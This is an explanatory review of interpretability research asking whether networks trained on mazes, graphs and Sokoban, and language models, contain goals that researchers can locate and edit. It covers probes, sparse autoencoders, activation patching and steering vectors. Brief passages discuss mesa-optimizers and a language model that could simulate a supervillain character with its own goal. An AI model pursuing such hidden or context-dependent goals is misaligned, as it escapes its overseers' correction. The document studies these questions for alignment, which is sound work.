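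Training data affects whether a network learns such an algorithm. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) prove that training a simplified transformer on graphs too large for it pushes it toward a heuristic based on how many edges each node has.

The path-finding transformer in *Spectral Journey* (2025) predicts shortest paths using distances between its internal codes for edges, rather than tracing the graph layer by layer. Editing its goal would presumably mean changing the point from which it measures distance.

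### Reading a maze from one token

In maze experiments, the prompt lists which neighbouring cells connect, in random order, followed by the start, the target and a marker that opens the path. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on the residual stream at that marker, one for each of the four sides of every cell, or 144 for a 6×6 maze. In a network with 9.6 million parameters, the probes could reconstruct the whole maze from that position alone, and they were most accurate at layer 2.

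The marker comes after the target, so the network could have combined the map with the goal by the time it reaches the marker. The list of connections comes before the start and the target, so the network has to process the list without the goal, as the tree transformer does.

A smaller network, trained on mazes without forks, also gives a clue about where the goal enters. One early head consistently attended to the marker just after the target. Ivanitskiy and colleagues suspect that a later head uses this to find the target itself, and that the network then uses the target to choose at forks and to recognise the end of the path. They didn't test this by removing or changing the heads.

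In their behavioural results on one set of 6×6 mazes, 99.2% of the larger network's paths reached the target, but only 84.0% avoided crossing walls. The smaller network, which had not trained on mazes with forks, reached the target on 94.5% of the same mazes and avoided crossing walls on 37.5%. Both networks sometimes output an illegal path and then the target. If researchers edited the goal and checked only where the path ended, they could mistake this for a new plan.

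### Adding and removing connections

Researchers had trouble using the probes to change what the maze networks did. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation based on two newer networks, Stan and Terry, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters. Terry represents each connection with a single direction in the residual stream. Stan uses two directions, one specific to the connection and one shared by all connections. A probe for a connection in Stan would mix the two, so moving activations along the probe's direction would also change the shared part.

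To separate such directions, Spies and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a longer list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the original vector from the list. Its training balances two aims:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k$$

$x$ is the original vector, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and $f_k$ is the non-negative strength of feature $k$. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises using many features at once. With an autoencoder, unlike a probe, researchers don't have to specify in advance what to look for. For these networks, the autoencoder turned 512 numbers into 2,048 features, of which roughly 20 to 30 were active at a time.

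The prompt has a semicolon after each connection, and attention heads in the first layer gather information about the two connected cells at that semicolon. Spies and colleagues trained decision trees, which classify examples through a series of yes-or-no tests, to predict which connection came before a semicolon, using the features at that semicolon. This identified the features for individual connections. When the researchers replaced a head's output with its average from mazes without a given connection, the features for that connection changed, which is independent evidence that they were identified correctly.

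They then edited the maze inside the network. They added a connection by setting its feature to a high value at every semicolon after the first layer, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. They tried this on 200 examples for each connection feature and counted an edit as successful if the network's path suited the altered maze.

Adding a connection to Stan worked in 35% of cases. Every removal failed, but Stan also failed on those prompts before the edit, so this is weak evidence about removing features. The training mazes had exactly one route between any two cells, and a maze with an extra connection needed a longer prompt than Stan could handle. Across both networks, adding connections generally worked better than removing them.

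The successful additions to Stan are more impressive than the 35% figure makes them seem, because Stan would have failed if the same extra connections had been in the prompt. Part of its planning ability therefore extends to mazes that it can't solve when they are given in the prompt.

### A new map or a new goal?

These edits change the map and leave the goal alone. The two kinds of edit should produce different routes:

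$$\begin{aligned}
\text{map edit:} &\quad \text{Route}(\text{map}_{new}, \text{goal}_{old}) \\
\text{goal edit:} &\quad \text{Route}(\text{map}_{old}, \text{goal}_{new})
\end{aligned}$$

A maze with six cells shows why the difference is easy to miss:

```
S — A   G
|       |
B — C — D
```

| Edit | Correct route |
|---|---|
| None | S–B–C–D–G |
| Add a connection between A and G | S–A–G |
| Change the goal from G to A | S–A |

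Both edits change the first step from B to A, so only the rest of the path shows whether an edit changed the network's map or its goal.

A successful map edit is good evidence that the network plans with its internal map. But a network that could only plan routes to G would also take the new shortcut, so the edit isn't evidence that the network can accept a different goal.

A map edit makes the network's knowledge of the maze false but leaves its goal the same. If the goal is G, no change to the walls would make the network plan a route that ends at A. Wentworth's proposal needs the opposite kind of edit, which changes the AI's goal and keeps its knowledge accurate.

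Sparse autoencoders might still help edit the goal. If an autoencoder trained at the path positions learned a separate feature for each target cell, researchers could turn off the old target's feature and turn on the new one's. The results on connections suggest that turning off the old target could be harder.

### Plans to retarget maze transformers

The maze researchers intended to study goals from the start. Ivanitskiy's original project proposal, *Understanding Search in Transformers*, includes exploring how to retarget a network's search. Ivanitskiy wrote that, in the best case, researchers would be able to detect and set which states the network is targeting, but didn't think this was particularly likely. tilmanr and colleagues predicted that the network might represent its target explicitly in some layers, and called goal retargeting an exciting long-term experiment. A poster by Ivanitskiy,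 Spies and colleagues, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, lists retargeting among the next steps.

One experiment in the original proposal would leave the goal out of the prompt, so the network would have to learn it. For example, every cell could have a number between 0 and 1, and the network could train on routes to the nearest cell with a number above 0.8. Researchers could then change the distribution of numbers to find out what the network had learned to target. They could also add example routes to cells with numbers below 0.2 and see whether the network headed for high numbers, low numbers or both.

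A network whose goal was trained into its weights would be closer to the situation Wentworth describes than one that reads its target from the prompt. Researchers would have to find the goal before they could change it. They would also have more trouble knowing whether they had found all of it, because they couldn't compare the edited run with a run prompted with the new goal.

A later proposal from the project, *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, again includes goal representation and retargeting as a possible direction, with explicit or implied goals. No results seem to have followed. The 2024 paper on Stan and Terry edits only connections, and *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) lists only findings about internal maps in its summary of research on maze transformers.

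### What would a goal edit mean when the network writes out its steps?

Yang and colleagues analyse a one-layer transformer that writes out the path from the goal to the root and then reverses it. The last column of the input contains the goal. The proof assumes training on perfect binary trees of a fixed depth, but the learned rule also works on trees of other shapes and sizes.

Suppose one branch of a tree is r→a→b→c, another is r→d→e→k, and the goal is c. The network writes a pair of nodes at each step:

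| Stage | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Backward | (c, b), (b, a), (a, r) |
| Forward | (r, a), (a, b), (b, c) |

In the backward stage, the network looks up edges in the prompt. In the forward stage, it looks up pairs it has already written and reverses them.

Changing the goal from c to k before the first step should produce the path to k. In a one-layer network, however, this is almost the same as changing the prompt, because it has no intermediate layers that could hold the goal in another form. Changing the original goal after the backward stage should not affect the forward stage, which only needs the written pairs.

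Researchers could instead edit what the network has written. If they changed only the first pair, from (c, b) to (k, b), the forward stage should produce r–a–b–k, which ends at the new goal but is invalid because the tree has no edge from b to k. To get a valid path, they would have to replace the entire backward path, which means doing the planning themselves.

This network therefore has no lasting goal for researchers to edit. The latest node in the climb directs the next backward step, and that node changes every time the network writes.

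### Related edits in 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have edited the goal separately from the map in a transformer trained on graphs or mazes. In the closest maze experiments, *One Model, Two Roles* (2026) restricts which cells a network can attend to, and *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) replaces one of a model's two internal states with the corresponding state from a different maze. Replacing the lower-level state reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points at every step tested. Replacing the higher-level state had little effect until the final step, where it reduced the share by 26 points.

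These drops show that the model needs the states, but not that either one contains an editable goal. The other maze has different walls and a different start as well as a different target, so the swap doesn't isolate the effect of changing the target. The share of valid paths could also fall because the swap damaged the plan without redirecting it. To test for redirection, researchers would have to keep the walls and start the same, change only the target, and check for valid paths to the new target.

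Arghal and colleagues came closer with GPT-OSS-20B, the language model they asked to navigate a grid. They paired runs that differed in either the model's position or the goal's position, and patched activations from one run into the other. They tried patching at the whole grid description, at only the cells that differed, and at the points just before and after the model's reasoning. Patching a single layer never changed the next move in 456 runs, while patching all the layers always did. In 144 control runs where the correct move was the same either way, the patches left the move unchanged, so they didn't simply disrupt the model.

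The model may still have a goal representation even though patches at single layers failed. Later tokens can read the grid description at every layer, so a patch at one layer leaves the original information available at others. Patching the grid description at every layer is nearly equivalent to giving the model a new description, so the successes are weak evidence for a search module. Almost any network that uses the description would respond to a new one.

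## Has editing a goal redirected other kinds of network?

Editing a goal has redirected other kinds of network, but only partly. The clearest case is a network that moves a mouse through mazes. Researchers changed a single number inside it, and the mouse often went to the place they had chosen, but real cheese in the same place attracted it more strongly. Other researchers have redirected networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban, mostly by changing the planned moves rather than the goal. In language models, researchers have edited both plans and goals.

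### A maze network with two goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning, using rewards rather than examples of correct routes. At each step the network receives a picture of the whole maze and outputs a probability for each of five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Each convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in a grid and outputs a stack of new grids, called channels.

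The network earned a reward whenever the mouse reached the cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares of the maze, so a tendency to head for the top-right corner helped the network earn rewards.

When the cheese is not in the top-right corner, the mouse still goes to it in some mazes. In others it passes the cheese and heads for the corner, and in some it reaches neither.

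Mini and colleagues wanted to know whether the choice was random. They analysed 5,239 mazes that had a *decision square*, a fork where the route to the cheese separates from the route to the corner. Somebody who always predicted "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model raised this to 82.4% with three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
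- the walking distance from the fork to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was larger. The effect of straight-line distance from the fork is surprising, because only the walking distance affects how soon the mouse gets its reward. Suppose two pieces of cheese are both 12 steps away, but one is just behind a wall and the other is at the far end of a long corridor. The mouse is more likely to go for the one behind the wall. The distances are strongly correlated, which makes their separate effects hard to measure, but the direction of each effect stayed the same in 2,000 random splits of the data.

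So the network has at least two goals, and the maze affects which one it pursues. An edit that changes where the cheese seems to be would not remove the network's tendency to head for the corner.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and looked at how each channel changed. In 11 of the 128 channels, the positive values moved with the cheese.

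To test whether the network uses these channels, they copied all eleven from a run on another maze, a form of activation patching. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, copying them from a maze with the cheese in the same location should change nothing, no matter how the walls differ. Copying them from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse behave as if the cheese had moved.

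Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different location in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same location. The cheese's location therefore matters, but the channels also carry other information, since the second figure would be near zero if they carried only location.

The 40% figure counts any change of action, whether or not the new action leads toward the new cheese location, so it does not measure how often redirection succeeds. It also misses successful redirections when the old and new locations lie down the same branch of the fork, because the correct action is then unchanged.

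A broader measurement gave a weaker result. In 30 mazes, the researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square:

| Channels copied from another maze | Cheese in the same location | Cheese in a random location |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels, as expected. But copying those channels had most of its effect even when the cheese stayed in the same place. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that moving the cheese made less difference than it should have if the channels carried only its location. They suspect they may have picked channels that strongly influence actions in general. An average over all squares can also hide a big change at a few important forks.

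### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

In the best-known experiment, which is much simpler, the researchers set a single activation in channel 55, one of the eleven, to +5.5. They chose the activation at the position that corresponds to the square they wanted the mouse to reach. For example, a square four-fifths of the way across the maze corresponds to a position four-fifths of the way across the channel. They didn't change the picture or the other 32,767 activations at that layer, and they let the rest of the network run as usual.

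The mouse often went to the chosen square, sometimes ignoring real cheese in the same maze. This is a goal edit in the full sense because the researchers supplied only a location. The network still had to determine the route, using its own information about the walls.

However, the edit didn't remove the old goal. With real cheese in the maze, channel 55 and the other ten channels still had positive values at the cheese's position. The edit therefore added a second place that looked like cheese, whereas a complete goal edit would have moved the first.

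To measure how well the edit worked across a whole maze, Mini and colleagues used the *normalized path probability*. These mazes have no loops, so only one direct path leads from the start to any square. If the path has $t$ steps, the score is:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left( \prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i) \right)^{1/t}$$

Here $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct action $a_i$ at square $s_i$. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, which makes short and long paths comparable. For example, if the correct actions on a three-step path have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the score is the cube root of their product, 0.405, which is about 0.74.

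They targeted each square in a maze in turn, calculated its score, and plotted the scores as retargetability heatmaps. On 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, using a value of +1.0 in each.

The score of 0.647 doesn't mean that the mouse arrived 64.7% of the time. If every action on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would follow the path without a mistake only 1.3% of the time. At 0.695 it would do so 2.6% of the time, so a small difference in the score can double the chance of a perfect run. The mouse's chance of arriving eventually may be much higher than either percentage, because the formula ignores runs in which it takes a wrong step and comes back.

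The researchers removed the cheese from the maze for these measurements to reduce noise. The scores therefore measure how strongly the edited location attracts the mouse when there is no real cheese competing with it. They don't measure how often the edit would override an already active cheese goal.

### Why real cheese works better

Placing real cheese on a square produced higher scores than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network also tracks cheese outside the eleven channels. Real cheese changes the input image, and therefore every layer, whereas each edit is made halfway through the network and changes at most eleven numbers.

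The edit may also have been too crude, which could explain part of the gap. Real cheese creates a pattern of positive and negative values that differs from channel to channel, and the researchers replaced it with the same number in each. Editing several channels worked better than editing one, even when the single edit was much stronger, so insufficient strength doesn't fully explain the gap.

Real cheese serves here as the equivalent of putting the new goal in the prompt, and the gap shows that the edit was incomplete.

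### Why distant targets resist

The edit works best on squares near the route from the start, in the bottom left, to the top-right corner, and scores fall with distance from that route. The researchers saw the same pattern when they copied channels from other mazes. If the cheese in the other maze was in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway.

The two goals probably explain this. The edit changes where the cheese seems to be, but not how the network weighs cheese against the corner. In unedited mazes the mouse often ignores real cheese far from the corner, so it isn't surprising that it also ignores an edited location there. The network's preference for the corner doesn't follow the new goal, just as the fixed rule that favoured one branch didn't in the earlier examples.

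Distant squares have low scores even before the edit, though, because the unedited mouse rarely goes near them. To account for this, Mini and colleagues divided the score after the edit by the score before it. The ratio was above 1 at every distance, so on average the edit helped even where the mouse usually failed to reach the target square.

The same team had described the experiments in an earlier blog post, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023). The post includes one maze where the edit hardly works. It also points out that the network could easily have been harder to redirect. If the network had used the cheese's location to infer where the top-right corner was, editing one channel to put the cheese on the left while another still put it on the right could have ruined its ability to navigate. Instead, the mouse usually moved sensibly when the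 channels conflicted.

### Subtracting the cheese and adding it

Mini and colleagues also tried to change how strongly the network pursued each goal. They ran it on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at the start, and took the difference between the two sets of activations:

$$v_{\text{cheese}} = \text{Activ}(\text{maze with cheese}) - \text{Activ}(\text{maze without cheese})$$

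They then added a multiple of this *cheese vector* to the activations at every step. A vector used in this way is called a steering vector. In 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn toward the cheese at the decision square, but adding it made no difference.

At the start square, subtracting the vector cancels the effect of the cheese and restores the activations of the empty maze. The result is less obvious once the mouse has moved, because the researchers kept using the vector from the start square. Using random numbers of a similar size instead made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the subtraction wasn't just damaging the network.

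The blog post suggests that subtracting the vector works and adding it doesn't because the vector may affect whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it removes that detection, but adding it only signals cheese that the network has already detected. For example, suppose one activation is 3 when there is cheese on a certain square and 0 when there isn't, and later layers respond only to whether it is above 1. Subtracting 3 brings it to 0, so later layers respond as if the cheese weren't there. Adding 3 brings it to 6, which has the same effect on later layers as 3.

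This explanation predicts that a vector from one maze will also work in another maze with cheese in the same position, and it does. The vector also works when the cheese is within about two squares of that position, but usually fails when the cheese is further away. The explanation is incomplete, because in a few mazes the mouse behaves differently after the subtraction than it does when there is no cheese.

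To make a vector for the corner, Mini and colleagues compared the original maze with a version in which a path led to the extreme top right. Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to. This is the reverse of the result for cheese, and they found it surprising. Perhaps the vector represents only the opportunity to go further into the corner, and the basic tendency to go that way comes from elsewhere.

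Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects. These vectors are less useful for retargeting than the edit to channel 55, because they make the network favour one of its existing goals over the other, whereas the edit to channel 55 can direct it to a square with neither cheese nor a corner.

None of these experiments shows how the later layers turn a location into a route. They might run a search or combine local rules that draw the mouse around walls toward whatever looks like cheese. The edit shows that the goal's location is one input to that process, but not the only one.

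### How a Sokoban network represents its plan

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes until each one is on a target square. It can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The puzzles in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an 8×8 area.

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which is convolutional and recurrent. It keeps an internal state from one move to the next and runs the same three layers three times before each move. Because it reuses its weights, Ivan Vendrov's objection to the recursion argument doesn't apply to it.

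Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in the state of such a network. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the picture of the puzzle. The predictions for all 64 squares form a map of arrows that usually connect boxes to targets.

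Bush and colleagues watched these arrows extend forward from boxes and backward from targets, with several routes growing at once. Sometimes the network started on a short route and then replaced it with a longer one, apparently because the short one was blocked. It also changed which box it planned to push to which target. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves before it started, the arrows became more accurate.

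### Forcing the longer route

To test whether the arrows control behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its direction for the correct turn to a square where the long route begins. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route.

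The experiment used 200 puzzles in which the agent had to walk somewhere and 200 in which it had to push a box. The control applied the same edits with random directions of similar size.

| Layer edited | Walking: trained probe | Walking: random | Pushing a box: trained probe | Pushing a box: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
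| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rate varied a lot from one set of random directions to another. In some puzzles, disturbing the short route was evidently enough to make the agent take the long one. The evidence is clearest for box-pushing after an edit to the third layer, where edits using the trained probe succeeded 80.6% of the time and random edits almost never did.

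These puzzles were handmade and fairly easy. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested edits on standard puzzles from a difficult set. They used a more precise method, which changes the activations $h$ by the smallest amount that brings a probe's reading up to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2} \max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

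Here $p$ is the probe's direction and $h \cdot p$ is the probe's current reading. If the reading is 12 and the chosen level is 30, the edit raises the reading by 18. If the reading is already above 30, the edit changes nothing.

| What the edit changed | Probe's F1 score | Average success | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
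| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target the agent will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average for boxes is much lower than the best case because the network tended not to make pushes that would get a box stuck. The best case allows for this by counting a success if any of the three alternative directions works without an obvious dead end.

The network didn't always carry out the move that the researchers wrote into its state, because something else, perhaps its information about the walls and the remaining targets, could override the edit.

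### Path channels

A year later, part of the same team found a simpler way to read the plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines all 96 channels in the network's three layers. In 20 of them, a strong activation on a square means that the agent will later push a box off that square in a particular direction. Another 10 do the same for the agent's own movements, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call all 59 of these channels *path channels*.

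They checked the labels by erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier moves. This reduced the number of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

Because the plan is stored in individual channels, the researchers could work out from the weights how the network builds it. Filters that respond to boxes and targets start short pieces of path next to them. Other filters extend each piece one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Walls produce negative activations, which stop the extension. The extending filters can also carry these negative values back along a path that has hit a wall, erasing its last few steps so that another path can grow. When two paths compete for the same box, the stronger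 one suppresses the weaker.

In one large puzzle, the researchers changed the negative values near a wall to positive ones. The network could no longer backtrack and planned a route through the wall.

They also edited the channels directly to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take, on 10,000 moves:

| Channels edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, spread over the whole grid | 99.7% |
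| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent paths together | 88.1% |
| Box paths | 86.3% |
| Agent paths | 53.2% |

The agent paths score lower because they only matter when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves when it was pushing one. The highest scores come from the channels nearest to the output, where the network has already chosen its action. An edit there is like writing the answer into a transformer's last layer. The 86.3% for box paths is more interesting, because the network still has to compute how the agent should move to make the box follow the edited path.

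Taufeeque and colleagues replicated their main findings (path channels, extension filters and competition between paths) in four more networks that they trained separately.

### Editing a plan is different from editing a goal

If a network computes a plan from a map and a goal, researchers can intervene before or after the computation:

$$\text{plan} = \text{Planner}(\text{map}, \text{goal})$$

Editing a goal changes an input to the planner and leaves the network to produce the new plan, whereas editing a plan changes some or all of the output, so researchers have to know which moves they want. Bush and colleagues edited the plan when they sent a box the long way round. The network still pursued the same goal, and the puzzle ended with every box on a target.

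In a nearly empty puzzle, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the direction of a box for four moves, and the agent followed. When they stopped on the fifth move, the network calculated a shorter route from where it was and abandoned theirs. In most cases where they had forced a poor plan, the network found a better one as soon as they stopped. They had changed only the current square, and they suggest that other squares still contained information that contradicted the edit.

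An obstacle would also distinguish a goal edit from a plan edit. Suppose an edit makes the network push a box toward the west side of the room instead of the east, and a wall then blocks the best route west. If the edit changed the goal, the network should search for another route west, but if it changed only the plan, the network should go back to pushing the box east.

A plan edit therefore can't do what Wentworth's proposal requires. Researchers would have to overrule the AI's plan at every step and plan well enough themselves to know what to write. If they stopped, the AI would go back to its original goal.

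The closest these studies come to editing a goal is trying to change which target the agent fills next, which worked only 4.6% of the time on average. This is weak evidence that the network can't be retargeted, because the probe wasn't very accurate, and Taufeeque and colleagues later argued that such probes pick up channels that merely correlate with the plan. The agent also has to fill all four targets eventually, so choosing which comes next is itself part of the plan.

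A better test would move a target in the network's internal representation and leave the picture unchanged. Eight channels mainly represent the locations of targets, though some also represent boxes or the agent. None of the Sokoban studies appears to have tried to move a target by editing these channels. Editing them might not be enough, because every layer also receives the picture each time it runs. The filters that start paths next to targets work directly from the picture, so they would keep starting paths at the old location. Researchers would have to change that input as well, which is close to changing the picture itself.

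Even a successful edit of this kind would change only where the targets are. The rule that boxes belong on targets is built into the filters, which start and stop paths at targets. No activation seems to encode this rule in a way that would let researchers replace it with, for example, "put the boxes as far apart as possible".

The preference for short routes is another part of the objective with no obvious place to edit. The agent loses 0.1 points for each move in training, so it should prefer shorter routes, and it usually does. The network picks short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and it doesn't appear to store the lengths of routes and compare them.

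Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two partial routes into the network's starting state, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left three squares out of the long route and two out of the short one, it chose the short one. Researchers would have to change the network's weights to make it prefer long routes in general.

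The two Taufeeque papers differ on whether the network searches. In 2024 the team reported with low confidence that it does not, since they found no sign of several plans, each with its own value. The 2025 paper describes competing paths whose activations act somewhat like values, and it presents the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer, an AI that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. The later analysis is more detailed and gives good evidence that the network plans. But a network can plan without having its goal in one place, and this one's goal seems to be spread across the picture, the target channels and the weights.

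### Language models

The maze researchers hoped that similar edits would work on language models. Their blog post proposes that adding simple vectors to a model's activations could deeply change its alignment-related properties. For example, researchers might take the difference between the activations on prompts that invite nice and not-nice replies, and add it to the activations in later runs. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, gave a 60% chance early on that such edits could quickly remove or modify a language model's values. He lowered this to 35% after several other vectors failed in the maze network, then raised it to 65%.

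The rhyme experiments in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, come closer to editing a destination. The researchers found that a model writing rhyming verse represents a candidate for the last word of a line before it writes the line. When they suppressed that representation or replaced it with one for another word, the earlier words in the line changed as well as the last. This is evidence that the planned word shapes the words that lead up to it.

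Changing the planned word is a goal edit if we consider only the line, because the word is the line's destination and the model finds its own way there, as the mouse does after an edit to channel 55. In the poem as a whole, though, the word is only a means of making a rhyme. Suppose the first line ends in "day" and the model plans to end the second with "play". If researchers suppress "play" and the model ends with "stay", the edit has changed the destination but left the goal of rhyming intact, and that goal determined the new word.

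Wentworth answered Rohin Shah by proposing to retarget only the outermost call to the search, but the rhyme experiments edit an inner call. Researchers changed a subgoal and the model built a coherent line around the new one, which doesn't show that they could edit the model's reason for writing a rhyme in the same way.

The rhyme results also rest on different evidence from the Sokoban results. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the explanations in Lindsey's paper come from measuring effects on particular prompts and hold only for those prompts. Their account of the Sokoban network comes largely from its weights, which are the same for every puzzle.

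Sen Sharma and colleagues' task swap on a coding model is a better example of a goal edit than the rhyme experiments, because it changed which program the model was writing, not just one word of its output. But the replacement task came from a prompt that the model could already follow, so the swap only tested whether researchers can switch a model between tasks that prompts can already set. It did not test whether they can give the model a goal that no prompt could.

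## What can be done if there is no search module to retarget?

Researchers who find no search module in a network can edit any goals they find, train the network based on its behaviour, build a different system that takes a goal as input, or state the goal in text and read the reasoning that follows. How well each option works depends on why the module is missing. The network may combine parts that use the goal with parts that don't, pursue different goals in different contexts, rely on many heuristics, or search by writing and by taking repeated actions.

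### Mixtures, several goals and heuristics

The tree transformer uses the goal in only part of its computation, since its climb starts from the goal but its one-step lookahead ignores it. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) describe a simpler case in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, where transformers carry out depth-first search, following one route until it reaches a dead end, then backing up and trying the next. The prompt lists a graph's edges, the target and the starting node, and the network writes down every node it visits, including the ones it returns to.

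In the two-layer version, one attention head favours children of the current node that the network hasn't visited. Another head gives a lower score to the node it came from:

$$\text{score}(v) \approx \begin{cases} c_1 & \text{if } v \text{ is an unvisited child} \\ c_2 & \text{if } v \text{ is the node it came from} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad c_1 > c_2 > 0$$

The network therefore goes forward if it can and otherwise goes back. The formula doesn't include the target, and the target matters only because the run stops when the network reaches it. Ma and Sojoudi prove that training can produce this rule if they fix the first layer in advance. They tested it on 64,325 situations from 300 random graphs.

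This network can reach any target that a path leads to, so it fits Wentworth's broad definition of search. But it would fail a goal edit, because changing the target inside the network would not change any of its steps. Researchers would have to change the condition that stops the run instead.

Deeper versions do use the target. A network with $k$ layers, where $k$ is at least 3, can check whether any unvisited child is within $2^{k-3}$ edges of the target. If so, it moves to such a child. Otherwise, it uses the rule that ignores the target. Ma and Sojoudi designed these networks by hand and did not train them.

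A small graph shows what would happen if researchers changed the target of a three-layer version, which can see one edge beyond each child:

```
S → A → C
S → B → G
    B → E → H
```

| Target | Nodes the network writes |
|---|---|
| G | S, B, G |
| H | S, A, C, A, S, B, E, H |

With target G, the network detects at S that B is one edge from G. With target H, B is two edges away, so neither child passes the check and the network tries A first. The edit succeeds because the network reaches H, but the first step changes from B to A even though the direct routes to both targets begin with B. Someone who looked only at that step would think the edit had failed.

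A network with several goals presents a different problem, because editing one goal leaves the others in place. The maze network's attraction to the top-right corner survived edits to the cheese. *Is Interpretability All We Need?*, a post about alignment, describes a language model as a simulator of many human-like characters. Training can make the model prefer helpful characters, but a request for a superhero comic may still lead it to simulate a supervillain. Each character could have its own coherent goal, active only while the model is simulating that character.

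A model that relies on heuristics may not represent a goal. For instance, a customer-service model might have learned to apologise to angry customers, refund small amounts and pass legal threats to a manager. Together these habits look like a goal of keeping customers satisfied, but there may be no activation encoding that goal to overwrite.

### Search in text and through repeated actions

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. A network that searches very little in each pass can still search over many passes, because each pass can use the text or actions that earlier passes produced.

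Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, studied a transformer that must find a hidden goal in a tree it can't see. At each step, the network is told which node it has reached and whether that node is a branching point, a wrong leaf or the goal. It then moves up or takes one of the branches down. One attention head tracks the branches it has already tried from the current node and makes it less likely to take them again. The other makes it more likely to go up from a wrong leaf and less likely to go up from a branching point. Once the network has tried every branch from a node, the penalties on trying them again outweigh the penalty on going up, so it goes up.

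During training, the network received a reward only for reaching the goal. After training on trees one level deep, it solved those almost perfectly but did badly on deeper ones, because it often failed to back out of exhausted branches. Further training on trees two levels deep fixed this. Yang and colleagues prove that, with enough training, the resulting network succeeds on much deeper trees with probability arbitrarily close to 1. They tested it on trees up to four levels deep.

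This is general and effective search, but the network has no goal representation for researchers to edit. It can't encode the goal's location because it has no information about it. The environment labels one leaf as the goal, so researchers have to move that label to redirect the network.

A related network does store something about its goals. If some branches contain the goal more often than others, and quick success earns more reward than slow success, the best policy is to try the likeliest branches first. The network can hold this order in its weights. For a tree with one level, the average number of moves is:

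$$E = \sum_i p_i\,(2i-1)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the goal is in the branch the network tries in position $i$. Each wrong branch adds two moves, one down and one back up. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, trying the most likely branch first takes 2 moves on average, and the opposite order takes 4. If the goal later became most common in the branch the network tries last, the network would still find the goal, but its stored order would slow it down. Editing that order in the weights would restore its speed without changing the goal it searches for.

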